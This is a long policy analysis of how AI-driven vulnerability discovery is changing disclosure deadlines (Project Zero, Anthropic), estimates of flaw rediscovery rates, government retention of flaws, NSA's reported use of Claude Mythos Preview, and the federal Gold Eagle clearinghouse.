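Project Zero announced on November 13 that it was replacing its 90+30 policy with "Full X", under which it publishes every flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). X is 90 now and will drop to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028.

The table shows how many days Google Project Zero would wait after reporting a flaw before publishing the details. The 47-day and 83-day fixes are Project Zero's examples for the old policy.

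| Policy | Maker's fix on day 20 | Maker's fix on day 47 | Maker's fix on day 83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90+30, until November 2026 | Day 50 | Day 77 | Day 113 |
| Full 90, from November 2026 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| Full 60, from February 2027 | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60, before the fix |
| Full 30, from January 2028 | Day 30 | Day 30, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

Until 2028, Project Zero waits longer than before to publish flaws that makers fix within about three weeks, although makers can ask it to publish sooner. Slower makers get less time than before. Project Zero also drops the 14-day grace period, which makers had needed for about one in eight of the flaws it reported since 2015.

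Silvanovich gives two reasons for dropping the 30 days that users had to install a patch. The first is that AI can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that she considers it reasonable, if imperfect, to assume that exploitation starts as soon as the patch appears. The second is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with each maker over whether a flaw counts as fixed. Software can apply a fixed date without any negotiation.

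Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from January 1, 2027. After a patch comes out, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. If a maintainer doesn't answer, it will aim to go to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. The window is still seven days if attackers are using the flaw.

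Anthropic makes two exceptions. It will agree on a separate timetable for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure or a technical standard. The shorter windows also don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

This second exception could cover more reports than the rule does. By November, Anthropic had sent most of its reports without an outside check. Its own staff may have looked at some of them, which might count as human review, but many could still fall outside the new deadlines.

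Anthropic also admitted that it had not enforced its earlier disclosure deadlines. It had reported some serious flaws more than 90 days earlier and never published them. In November it gave the maintainers of that software another 30 days. The delay was understandable, because publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws in volunteers' software would have been hard to defend. But software makers take a deadline seriously because they expect the finder to publish once it passes.

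### The dispute over less time

Anthropic's main argument is that when one model can find a flaw, another can too, so a flaw that used to stay secret for months may now do so for only weeks. The company says it is seeing more of this rediscovery, but its announcement includes no figure. The PHP case supports the argument, because two firms, and possibly attackers, found the same flaw. If secrecy fails that fast, a long disclosure window mostly helps the software's maker keep to its schedule.

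Its second argument is that AI can help write the fixes. Anthropic promises to send a patch or a workaround with its reports where it can. This speeds up what was often already the quickest part of the job. In the invented image library, the patch was one added line. Someone still has to check that a patch works and breaks nothing else, as curl's maintainers did with the faulty fix from Anthropic. OpenAI's idea of having models attack the patch before release could help with that check, though people would still have to judge the results.

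Neither argument helps users who haven't installed a fix. In the image-library example, the patch came out on day 30, but the phone's owner didn't install it until day 120. The old Project Zero policy would have published the details on day 60, 30 days after the patch but still 60 days before the owner installed it. Full 30 would publish them with the patch on day 30. That would make things worse only if attackers couldn't already work out the flaw from the patch.

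Silvanovich assumes that attackers can work out the flaw from the patch. She is probably right that a capable attacker could do this by late 2026, but attackers had done much less by autumn. Of the flaws the Glasswing firms published in the months after the launch, Mosk found only five that attackers first exploited in the 90 days after publication. His data end in October and cover a period when few attackers had models as strong as Mythos Preview, so makers shouldn't count on exploitation staying this rare.

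When Project Zero consulted makers, they feared that a sudden change would expose users while they were still speeding up their processes. They also said that a hard deadline would push them to fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of worse ones from other finders, and that companies with no hope of meeting it might stop trying. Google responded by phasing in the change over fourteen months. That deals with the worry about a sudden change and perhaps the worry that companies will stop trying. It doesn't keep makers from fixing less serious flaws first to meet a deadline, and that problem gets worse as more finders set short deadlines.

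Google and Anthropic also disagree on whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that severity doesn't change the chance that attackers will find a flaw, so every flaw should get the same deadline. But attackers choose which flaws to use, and Mosk's results fit the idea that they have limited capacity and pick the flaws with the best return. For a maintainer with two free evenings a week, Anthropic's split at least gives the dangerous flaws the earlier deadline. Project Zero can use a single rule because it reports only flaws with a substantial, demonstrated effect, and Silvanovich accepts that makers may treat poorer reports differently.

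Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux and support for it, had argued for patience a few weeks earlier. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post on the company's blog, Fox (2026) argues that the "raw velocity" of AI cannot override the need for a process that people run and that depends on trust. MuyLinux's *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), a Spanish article, argues that maintainers, distributors and operators need clear information and enough time to protect their users.

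Red Hat has a business interest in the matter. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reported in October that the company had opened its Lightwell service for such flaws to all customers. Anthropic and Google have an interest too, because they sell the models that are supposed to make fast fixing possible. Still, the objection fits the open-source record. If maintainers have patched 12 percent of Anthropic's reports under a 90-day policy, a 30-day policy with no more people to do the work will mainly lead to more unpatched flaws being published.

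Anthropic replies that it helps with the work. Besides suggesting patches, it offers maintainers free scans and six months of free access to Claude, and it agrees on a "sustainable pace" with a project before sending it a large batch of reports. Agreeing on a pace helps maintainers, but it also weakens the case for urgency, because the disclosure window starts only when Anthropic sends the report. A flaw that waits three months in Anthropic's queue and then gets a 30-day window stays secret for longer than one reported immediately with a 90-day window. If rediscovery is as common as the company believes, attackers can find a flaw just as easily while it is in the queue.

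A short disclosure deadline therefore makes most sense for a company with paid staff, which can hire more people or postpone other work. For a volunteer project, the number of reports it can handle matters more than the deadline on each one. A finder who wants to shorten the time users are at risk would do better to send such a project fewer reports, starting with the worst flaws, and to include well-tested fixes.

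Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reported on December 1 that the Linux kernel developers had gone further and now put bugs found with AI through their public process, with no period of secrecy. So many people were finding the same bugs with AI that keeping them private only delayed the fix.

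## 2017 to 2026: how often two parties find the same flaw

A government that keeps a flaw secret risks a hostile party finding it too. If rediscovery is rare, an agency can spy through the flaw for years at little extra risk to other users of the software, but if it is common, the agency soon loses exclusive use of the flaw while its own citizens stay exposed. One of Daniel's nine questions in 2014 was how likely someone else was to find the flaw, but officials had little public data to answer it with. The few published estimates were by-products of studies on other subjects.

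### "Nobody but us"

The NSA leaves a software flaw open when it judges that nobody else has the computing power, money or skill to exploit it. It calls such flaws "nobody but us", or NOBUS. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of a weakness in encryption that only someone with four acres of supercomputers could use.

Few software flaws meet that test. Exploiting the hypothetical image-library flaw takes one doctored picture, and some of the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers published were nearly as easy to use. A flaw bought from a dealer also fails, because the dealer can sell it again. Most flaws are safe from other people only while those people haven't found them, so the test depends on the rate of rediscovery.

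### Two studies in 2017

For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a private company that finds flaws and writes exploits shared records that outsiders almost never see, covering 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Some of the company's staff had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so its stock of exploits is a reasonable stand-in for a spy agency's.

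Three analysts recorded when the company had found each flaw and spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw searching databases, mailing lists and the web to see whether anyone had made it public. Ablon and Bogart assumed that the owner of such a stock would discard publicly known flaws once a year, and calculated what share became public in each year. The median was about 5.7 percent for one-year periods and under 1 percent for 90-day periods. Over the full 14 years, about 40 percent of the flaws became public.

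They also estimated that a flaw lasts 6.9 years on average after the company finds it. A quarter last less than 18 months, and another quarter last more than nine and a half years. Neither the type of mistake nor the operating system reliably predicted which flaws would last, and whether the source code was public made no clear difference. A review board therefore can't tell by category which flaws are safe to keep, at least from this sample.

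The 5.7 percent yearly rate and the 6.9-year average life are inconsistent. If 5.7 percent of flaws died each year, the average flaw would last about 17 years. An average life of 6.9 years implies that about 13.5 percent die each year. Part of the gap probably arises because 5.7 percent is the median of yearly figures that varied widely, and because only 127 of the exploits had dates good enough for the lifetime estimate. Quoting only the 5.7 percent makes the case for keeping flaws secret look stronger than quoting both figures would.

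The other study, Harvard's *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), covered flaws, nearly all rated high or critical in severity, reported to the makers of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party reported it before the fix came out. The first version, in July, put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20 percent a year.

That was too high, because many of the "duplicates" in Chrome's records came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. Herr and his co-authors went through the records by hand and published a corrected figure in October of 340 out of 2,679 flaws, or 12.7 percent. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox, 21.9 percent for Android and 3.5 percent for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL figure is based on two duplicates. Herr and his co-authors also dropped a calculation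 from the July abstract, quoted in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

Each result supported one side of the argument about the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a board acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose the flaws NSA holds. Herr told CyberScoop in July that with a rediscovery rate as high as the one he reported, agencies should keep fewer flaws or face "more aggressive scrutiny".

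### Why the answers differ

The Harvard data contain only reported flaws. They leave out flaws too obscure for anyone but a spy agency to find, which pushes the rate up. The RAND sample starts from flaws that professionals had thought worth turning into exploits, typically about three weeks' work each. Difficulty seems to affect the rate. Figures that the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues show duplicate reports for 16.9 percent of its most severe flaws and 28.1 percent of the next tier.

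The searchers also differed. Chrome and Android attract many researchers who use similar tools and compete for the same bounties. More than 60 percent of the repeat finds came within a month of the first report. Within three months, 9.5 percent of the Chrome flaws and 20.2 percent of the Android flaws had been found again, compared with RAND's figure of under 1 percent for the company's private stock.

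Both methods miss a finder who keeps quiet. If a foreign agency had found one of the company's flaws and used it carefully, Ablon and Bogart would have counted the flaw as still secret. They wanted to compare the stocks of two rival governments but had data on only one side, and they called the public record a weak substitute for the other side's stock. The Harvard count also stops when the fix appears and depends on software makers keeping good records. OpenSSL's records, for example, credit only one of the two parties that independently found Heartbleed.

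The only evidence from a real government stockpile comes from five serious flaws in the Shadow Brokers' release. Attackers had already been caught using one of them, and the software's maker had patched it. Herr and colleagues put this at 20 percent but advise skepticism, since nobody knows what share of the NSA's stockpile leaked. Before AI, then, a board could have defended any yearly rediscovery rate from about 6 to 20 percent. The lower half of that range is more likely for the kind of flaw an agency would keep.

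Flaws that the company bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. The sample is very small, but the result is some evidence against the US charter's exemption for flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements.

### When keeping a flaw is worth the risk

Let r be the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within a year. The flaw stays secret for one year with probability 1 − r, and for t years with probability (1 − r)^t if r doesn't change. The chance that someone has found it by year t is therefore:

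P(t) = 1 − (1 − r)^t

The table applies this to a stock of 100 flaws. The 50 percent rate is only an illustration, since nobody has measured a rate that high for a government's stock.

| Yearly rate | Found by others after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until half are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 6 | 16 | 25 | 12 years |
| 12.7% (Harvard, corrected) | 13 | 33 | 49 | 5 years |
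| 20% (top of Harvard's first estimate) | 20 | 49 | 67 | 3 years |
| 50% (illustration) | 50 | 88 | 97 | 1 year |

Rediscovery does no harm by itself. If a bounty hunter finds the flaw, the maker fixes it and the agency loses a tool. A government should keep a flaw only if:

value of the intelligence > P(t) × chance of hostile use × harm from that use

Suppose NSA wants to keep the image-library flaw for a year. The intelligence is worth 5 units, an attack on the public would do 100 units of harm, and anyone else who finds the flaw is 50 percent likely to attack with it. If the chance of someone else finding it that year is 5.7 percent, as in one of the 2017 studies, the expected harm is 0.057 × 0.5 × 100, or about 2.9 units, so NSA should keep the flaw. At the other study's 12.7 percent, the expected harm is about 6.4 units, so NSA should disclose it.

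No board can really measure the value of reading a foreign ministry's mail and the harm of closing a hospital in the same units. The formula also leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue reached North Korea. It overstates the benefit of disclosure too, because the danger lasts until users install the patch.

Looking at flaws one at a time also misses their combined risk. Healey's assumptions imply a US stock of about 18 flaws. Even if each has only a 5.7 percent chance of being found by somebody else within a year, the chance that at least one is found is 65 percent, assuming the flaws are independent. With 100 flaws, it is over 99 percent. Britain's inspectors asked GCHQ about this combined risk.

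### What AI search changes

The formula assumes a steady rate, which AI search makes hard to believe. People with different training and tools look in different places, but two people who give the same model the same program may well find some of the same flaws.

Anthropic cited rising rediscovery as a reason for shorter disclosure windows but gave no figure. It could probably calculate one, since its reviewers check whether someone has already reported a flaw.

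The closest figure to a measured rate in the field is a developer's estimate. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, told a mailing list in May that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, were arriving more than once. He added that the invalid reports were all wrong in different ways. A few weeks earlier, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, told the same list that independent groups using AI were reporting the same flaw while it was still secret. Another contributor had argued that people should treat any flaw an AI finds as already public.

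Bagnall's estimate of a third is well above Harvard's 12.7 percent, and both figures describe repeat reports to a software maker. But Bagnall was guessing about one project and didn't limit himself to serious flaws. Bugcrowd was already seeing duplicates for more than a quarter of its moderately serious flaws in 2017. His estimate therefore suggests a rise but doesn't show how large it is.

Controlled tests can measure overlap more exactly, though under easier conditions. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 code changes that had each introduced a real flaw into software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. They did not mention the flaws to the models. The two best models, xAI's Grok 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-6 sol, found 207 and 202 of the flaws. Together with a third model, the Chinese GLM 5.3, they found 238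 different flaws, so GPT-6 sol must have found at least 171 of Grok's 207, or about 83 percent.

That is far too high to use as a yearly rate, because the models were given the change to examine, while a real attacker has millions of lines of code to choose from. But it shows that using different companies' models does little to stop two parties from finding the same flaw.

The models also tended to miss the same flaws. All eight missed 23 of the 265, when fewer than one would be expected if their misses were independent. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether those flaws were hard to find, whether the models had learned from the same data, or whether the grading was too strict. An agency might rely on such blind spots and keep only the flaws that the models miss. It could check each flaw by running downloadable models on its own computers.

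Flaws that current models miss might not stay hidden for long. GPT-6 sol found half of the 117 flaws that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 sol, had missed. When the researchers ran Claude Opus 5.5 in a more thorough security-review program, at about ten times the cost, it found six of the flaws that all eight models had missed. The extra cost was a few dollars per search, which many parties could afford.

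Inexpensive models can also find many flaws that have already been found. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten such models on 95 flaws that their company, AISLE, had found with AI. The best model found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 85. The test was easier than a real search because AISLE gave each model the files that contained the flaw. The flaws were also public by then, so they might have been in some of the models' training data.

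Other results from the same study are more encouraging for anyone hoping to keep a flaw secret. Running the same model again often gave a different result, and a single attempt recovered on average only 68 percent of what four attempts did. Difficulty also varied by programming language. At least one model found every flaw in JavaScript, which runs much of the web, but all ten still missed nine of the 45 in C, even with the most help Simecek and colleagues gave them. Much low-level software is written in C, and many of the memory errors that spies like to use occur there.

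Rivals also catch up quickly, because downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only six to seven months. Suppose a government has 100 flaws that only the strongest closed model can find, and others rediscover them at 5.7 percent a year until downloadable models catch up after six months. If the rate then jumps to the illustrative 50 percent a year, others will have found about 31 of the flaws by the end of the year. A board that relied on the old rate would have expected six, and the yearly review in the US charter would come six months after the jump.

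AI has also made people's past failure to find a flaw much weaker evidence that the next search will fail. People find the easy flaws first, so a flaw that had stayed hidden for ten years was probably hard to find and likely to stay hidden. But Claude Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which people had missed for decades.

### If there are always more flaws

Frequent rediscovery would be surprising if software contained a nearly endless supply of flaws. If a program had fifty flaws, two people who each found ten at random would often find some of the same ones, but if it had millions, they almost never would. Security experts have argued for years about how plentiful flaws are. Ablon and Bogart contrast Schneier, who wrote in 2014 that flaws are plentiful, with the security researcher Dan Geer, who thought them scarce enough for the US government to buy up the whole market.

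If flaws are plentiful, the case for the agency keeping one secret is stronger, because others will seldom find the same flaw and because fixing it will barely hinder an attacker who can use another. Eric Rescorla had raised the second point in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, where he doubted that finding and patching flaws does much good in the long run.

Researchers can estimate how many flaws a program has from the overlap between two searches. Suppose two teams search the same program and each finds 100 flaws. If 20 are the same, the second team found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about a fifth of all the flaws in the program, and the total is around 500. If only one is the same, the total is nearer 10,000. Fixing the first team's 100 flaws would remove a fifth of the total in the first case and 1 percent in the second.

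The method underestimates the total number of flaws when both teams use similar models, because their findings will overlap even if many flaws remain. For Grok and GPT-6 sol, it estimates at most 245 flaws, but the test contained 265. The error could be much larger on a whole program, where two similar models might also choose the same files to read first. A rise in duplicate reports therefore doesn't prove that flaws are running out.

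The evidence from 2026 suggests that vulnerabilities are plentiful, at least in most software. People kept finding them in curl's heavily searched code, and attackers used about as many zero-days against the Glasswing firms' products after the surge in disclosures as before it. This is consistent with attackers having many flaws to choose from, although it may be too early to tell.

The best evidence on the other side comes from browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) used rediscovery in Chromium and Firefox to estimate how hard flaws were to find, and concluded that fixing them does make attackers' work harder. Both views can be right if programs contain a few easy-to-find flaws that people keep rediscovering and many that are hard to find. In that case, fixing the easy ones hurts unskilled attackers most.

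When flaws are plentiful, keeping any one of them is also worth less, which defenders of retention tend to leave out. If an agency can find a replacement next week, disclosing a flaw sets it back a week and the money spent on the search, and that loss belongs on the left side of the inequality. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD suggest that the search can be cheap. Ablon and Bogart already thought in 2017 that a few spares for each target might be enough, and that the owner could give similar flaws to the software's maker if doing so didn't expose the one it was using.

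By that reasoning, the best flaws to keep are those that are hard to replace, which are usually the ones a rival's model is least likely to find. A flaw that a cheap public model finds on its first attempt is a poor choice, because the agency can easily find another and others can easily find the same one.

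## April to September 2026: intelligence agencies and a federal clearinghouse

A government can now learn of new software flaws by running a private company's AI model or reading the reports the company sends out, without relying on its own researchers to find them. In the spring of 2026 the NSA was reportedly running Anthropic's model, and in July the White House opened a clearinghouse to collect companies' reports. The published rules on what agencies may do with flaws they learn of this way are sparse, and some predate the use of AI to find flaws by years.

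### What is known about NSA and Mythos Preview

In April, Axios' *Scoop* cited two unnamed sources as saying that NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview. One source said NSA was among the organizations whose access Anthropic had not announced, and one said other parts of the Defense Department were also using the model. Axios could not establish what NSA did with it. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and NSA did not reply.

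Bloomberg then reported that NSA was testing the model on Microsoft software. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) relays that the agency was comparing the model with its other tools and liked how fast it was. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg did not say which flaws the model had found, or whether NSA already knew of them.

Searching Microsoft's code could serve either defense or attack, because American agencies and foreign ministries both run Windows. EternalBlue, the NSA exploit behind the WannaCry outbreak, used a flaw in Windows. The best clue to the agency's purpose would be whether it sent Microsoft the results, but nobody has said publicly whether it did.

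In June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic engineers were working with NSA officials on using the Mythos model in offensive operations. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, says the engineers were teaching NSA staff to use the model and building custom applications for them. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI* says there were about six engineers and names China and Iran among the possible targets. Curry says it was unclear whether NSA had used the model in a live operation.

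Three news organizations reported that NSA had the model, so its access is very likely. The only evidence for the offensive work is one newspaper's report, and there is no public evidence that the model has found a flaw that NSA then used against anyone. Outlets repeating these reports have overstated the evidence. Daily Security Review, for example, writes that Axios had "confirmed" NSA's use, but Axios had two anonymous sources and no comment from the agency.

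Anthropic and government officials have said less on the record. Anthropic said in April that it had discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. NSA's British counterparts have said they have access through the AI Security Institute. In July a White House official said on a press call that the government would use Mythos to look for flaws to fix. None of these statements confirms the Financial Times report.

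The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps banks, hospitals and power companies defend themselves against cyberattacks. A second Axios report in April, also based on two unnamed sources, said CISA was not among the more than 40 organizations with access to the model. An Anthropic official said the company had briefed CISA on what the model could do. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like", but Axios could not tell whether that explained the delay in getting access.

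If both reports are right, NSA, the government's main hacking agency, had the strongest flaw-finding tool before CISA, its main civilian defender. NSA also defends government networks, so this doesn't mean that only attackers had the tool. But infrastructure operators look to CISA for warnings, and without the tool it could not examine for itself the flaws it was supposed to warn them about.

### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

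The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was trying to stop using Anthropic's products. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. During renegotiations early in 2026, the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February, the department moved to cut the company off and make its contractors do the same, labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

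The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in continuing to build Claude into its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The panel delayed the effect of its ruling.

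Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The dispute is unresolved, and Anthropic has won on one designation and so far lost on the other.

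The two uses that Anthropic refused don't include breaking into foreign computers or keeping flaws secret for that purpose, so the company could win its case and still help NSA with offensive work. Some people nonetheless take the quarrel as evidence that Anthropic would refuse to help the military attack anyone.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It deals mostly with defense. Section 2, for instance, directs CISA to help agencies and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate.

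Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", which AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. He had to consult the national cyber director, the secretary of defense (acting through the head of NSA) and the secretary of homeland security (acting through the head of CISA). The clearinghouse was to discover and validate flaws, coordinate scanning so that people didn't duplicate each other's work, and coordinate fixing the flaws and distributing patches. It was therefore meant to look for flaws as well as receive other people's reports.

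NSA has more power under section 3. The order calls for a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it plans to release it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners.

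The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview this way, the government could have had it a month before Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation.

An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, read the cut as a compromise between security officials and people who feared slowing the industry. They doubt that the order changes much, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to let a Commerce Department center test their models before public release. But the order widens the group of agencies that may get a model early to include NSA, which, unlike the Commerce center, hacks into computers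 as part of its work.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Yet in the same month officials made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos on security grounds, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. They relented weeks later. Developers may now hesitate to turn down a voluntary request because of this episode.

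The order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, retention or offensive hacking. It neither permits nor forbids an agency to keep a flaw found with a covered model. Section 5 says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a software maker could not use it to sue an agency that did not disclose a flaw.

disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, made a related complaint in its newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The order describes how the government will measure a model's ability to find flaws, but it gives no route by which the flaws reach the people who could fix them. The early-access period gets information from an AI laboratory to the government, not to defenders. Six weeks later the clearinghouse supplied part of that route.

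### How Gold Eagle works

The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, twelve days after the order's deadline for forming it. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws from many industries, but did not say how many.

The statement doesn't name a daily operator. According to The Record, Treasury houses Gold Eagle, while the Defense Department, Homeland Security and CISA support it. A September client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), describes Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department as joint managers. *Gold Eagle AI powered vulnerability coordination and remediation platform takes flight*, from the law firm Steptoe, lists the NSA director among the officials who make up the clearinghouse, although the order requires only consultation with him.

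Advising on how to set up a clearinghouse is different from reading the reports it receives, and the difference matters to a company deciding whether to send in an unpatched flaw. There is no published list of the agencies whose staff can open the reports.

Gold Eagle handles reports of flaws found with AI's help. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that its software screens and sorts the submissions, and CISA says it validates them and removes duplicates. The results go to makers through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website that finders, makers and coordinators have used since 2020 to exchange reports privately. Gold Eagle doesn't take reports of attacks in progress, which have their own channels, and CISA asks people with traditional disclosures to keep using VINCE directly. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability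 Disclosure Process* notes that VINCE accepts anonymous reports.

Suppose three companies' models find the bad multiplication in the invented image library in the same week. Without a clearinghouse, the volunteer maintainer gets three emails, each describing the mistake differently, and has to work out that they concern the same line of code. Gold Eagle could merge them into one checked report and tell her how urgent the flaw is. This would help projects like Samba that get many duplicate reports. But it works only if all three companies send their reports to Gold Eagle, which they don't have to do.

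A White House official also promised that engineers from industry and government would help fix flaws, and said Gold Eagle would use closed models such as Mythos to look for more. At launch, administrators had started collecting unpatched flaws but were still building a way to pass them without leaks to the people who needed them.

CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon, had hosted VINCE, a system for reporting software flaws, with CISA's sponsorship. On September 17 CISA replaced it with VINCE-NT, which CISA hosts and manages itself, according to French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. CISA says the new system is more secure and easier to use. The change also removes an outside body that stood between a finder and the government. The effect may be small, because CERT/CC already allowed early notice to its sponsors, but a finder who distrusts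 the government now has more reason to report flaws directly to the software's maker.

### Doubts about capacity, legal protection and trust

In August, Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. The White House boasted that it had built Gold Eagle with existing government authorities and resources. But CISA's resources had been shrinking, and Trump had proposed cutting as much as $707 million more from its next budget.

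Better sorting also doesn't produce patches. By May 22, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some had asked the company to slow down. Gold Eagle's most useful promise is therefore to provide engineers to help with fixes, but the White House didn't say how many. At a security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", which is sensible but implies that many flaws will wait.

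Companies' legal protection depends largely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields them from some lawsuits and regulatory action when they share information about threats. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. A White House official said at the launch that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Wiley Rein advised companies to check whether the law, even while in force, fully covered what they did through Gold Eagle, and suggested that a contract with the clearinghouse might fill gaps.

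In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said the government had given few details of how it would protect companies that report flaws. He thought companies might withhold reports, particularly when no fix exists, and wanted the law amended to protect them. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, was more hopeful. He said towns and small utilities can't find these flaws themselves and would gain most from shared reports.

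Barney worries about lawsuits and regulators. A company may also fear that an agency will use its report to break into someone's computer, a concern mostly missing from the public arguments over Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle is voluntary and exists to get flaws fixed, but it is as attractive to foreign spies as China's compulsory database, and the order gave NSA a say in setting it up.

### How a privately found flaw could reach a hacking unit

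An American agency can get a flaw through private AI in at least three ways. The table shows which published rules apply to each.

| What happens | Does the VEP charter require review? | Could a confidentiality agreement prevent review? | Does a published government rule bar offensive use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency runs a company's model and finds a flaw | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Only if the agreement covers the model's findings | None found |
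| An agency receives a company's report | Probably not, if the government plans to disclose quickly | Yes, if it forbids telling the maker | None found for Gold Eagle; a 2015 law limits some uses |
| An agency finds a flaw with a model it has before release | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Possibly, and the order provides for such agreements | None found |

**An agency runs the model.** If an NSA analyst uses Mythos Preview to find a flaw in Windows, NSA has discovered it. The flaw is new and not publicly known, so it should go to the interagency board. The charter does not exempt flaws found with someone else's software.

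Deciding when a flaw counts as discovered is difficult. By November, reviewers had checked only about a sixth of Anthropic's candidate flaws in open-source software. The 2017 charter sets no deadline for checking candidates found by AI, so an agency could leave thousands unconfirmed and submit a flaw only when it wanted to use it. This might be reasonable, since the board could not handle thousands of unconfirmed candidates, but it would leave all the software's users exposed in the meantime, without any other department knowing.

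A non-disclosure agreement would normally protect Anthropic's secrets, such as how the model works. A flaw in Microsoft's code is not one of those secrets, so an ordinary agreement should leave NSA free to report it and the board free to review it. But NSA's terms with Anthropic are not public, and a clause covering everything the model produces could make the flaw exempt under the charter.

The custom applications that Anthropic's engineers were reportedly building could give an operator access to a target without revealing the flaw they exploit, like the tool the FBI used in the San Bernardino case. The board would then have nothing to review. There is no evidence that the NSA applications work this way. To rule it out, a government would need to require such tools to record the flaws they use.

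GCHQ could also use its own access to the model to find a flaw and pass it to NSA under an agreement that keeps the flaw out of the American review.

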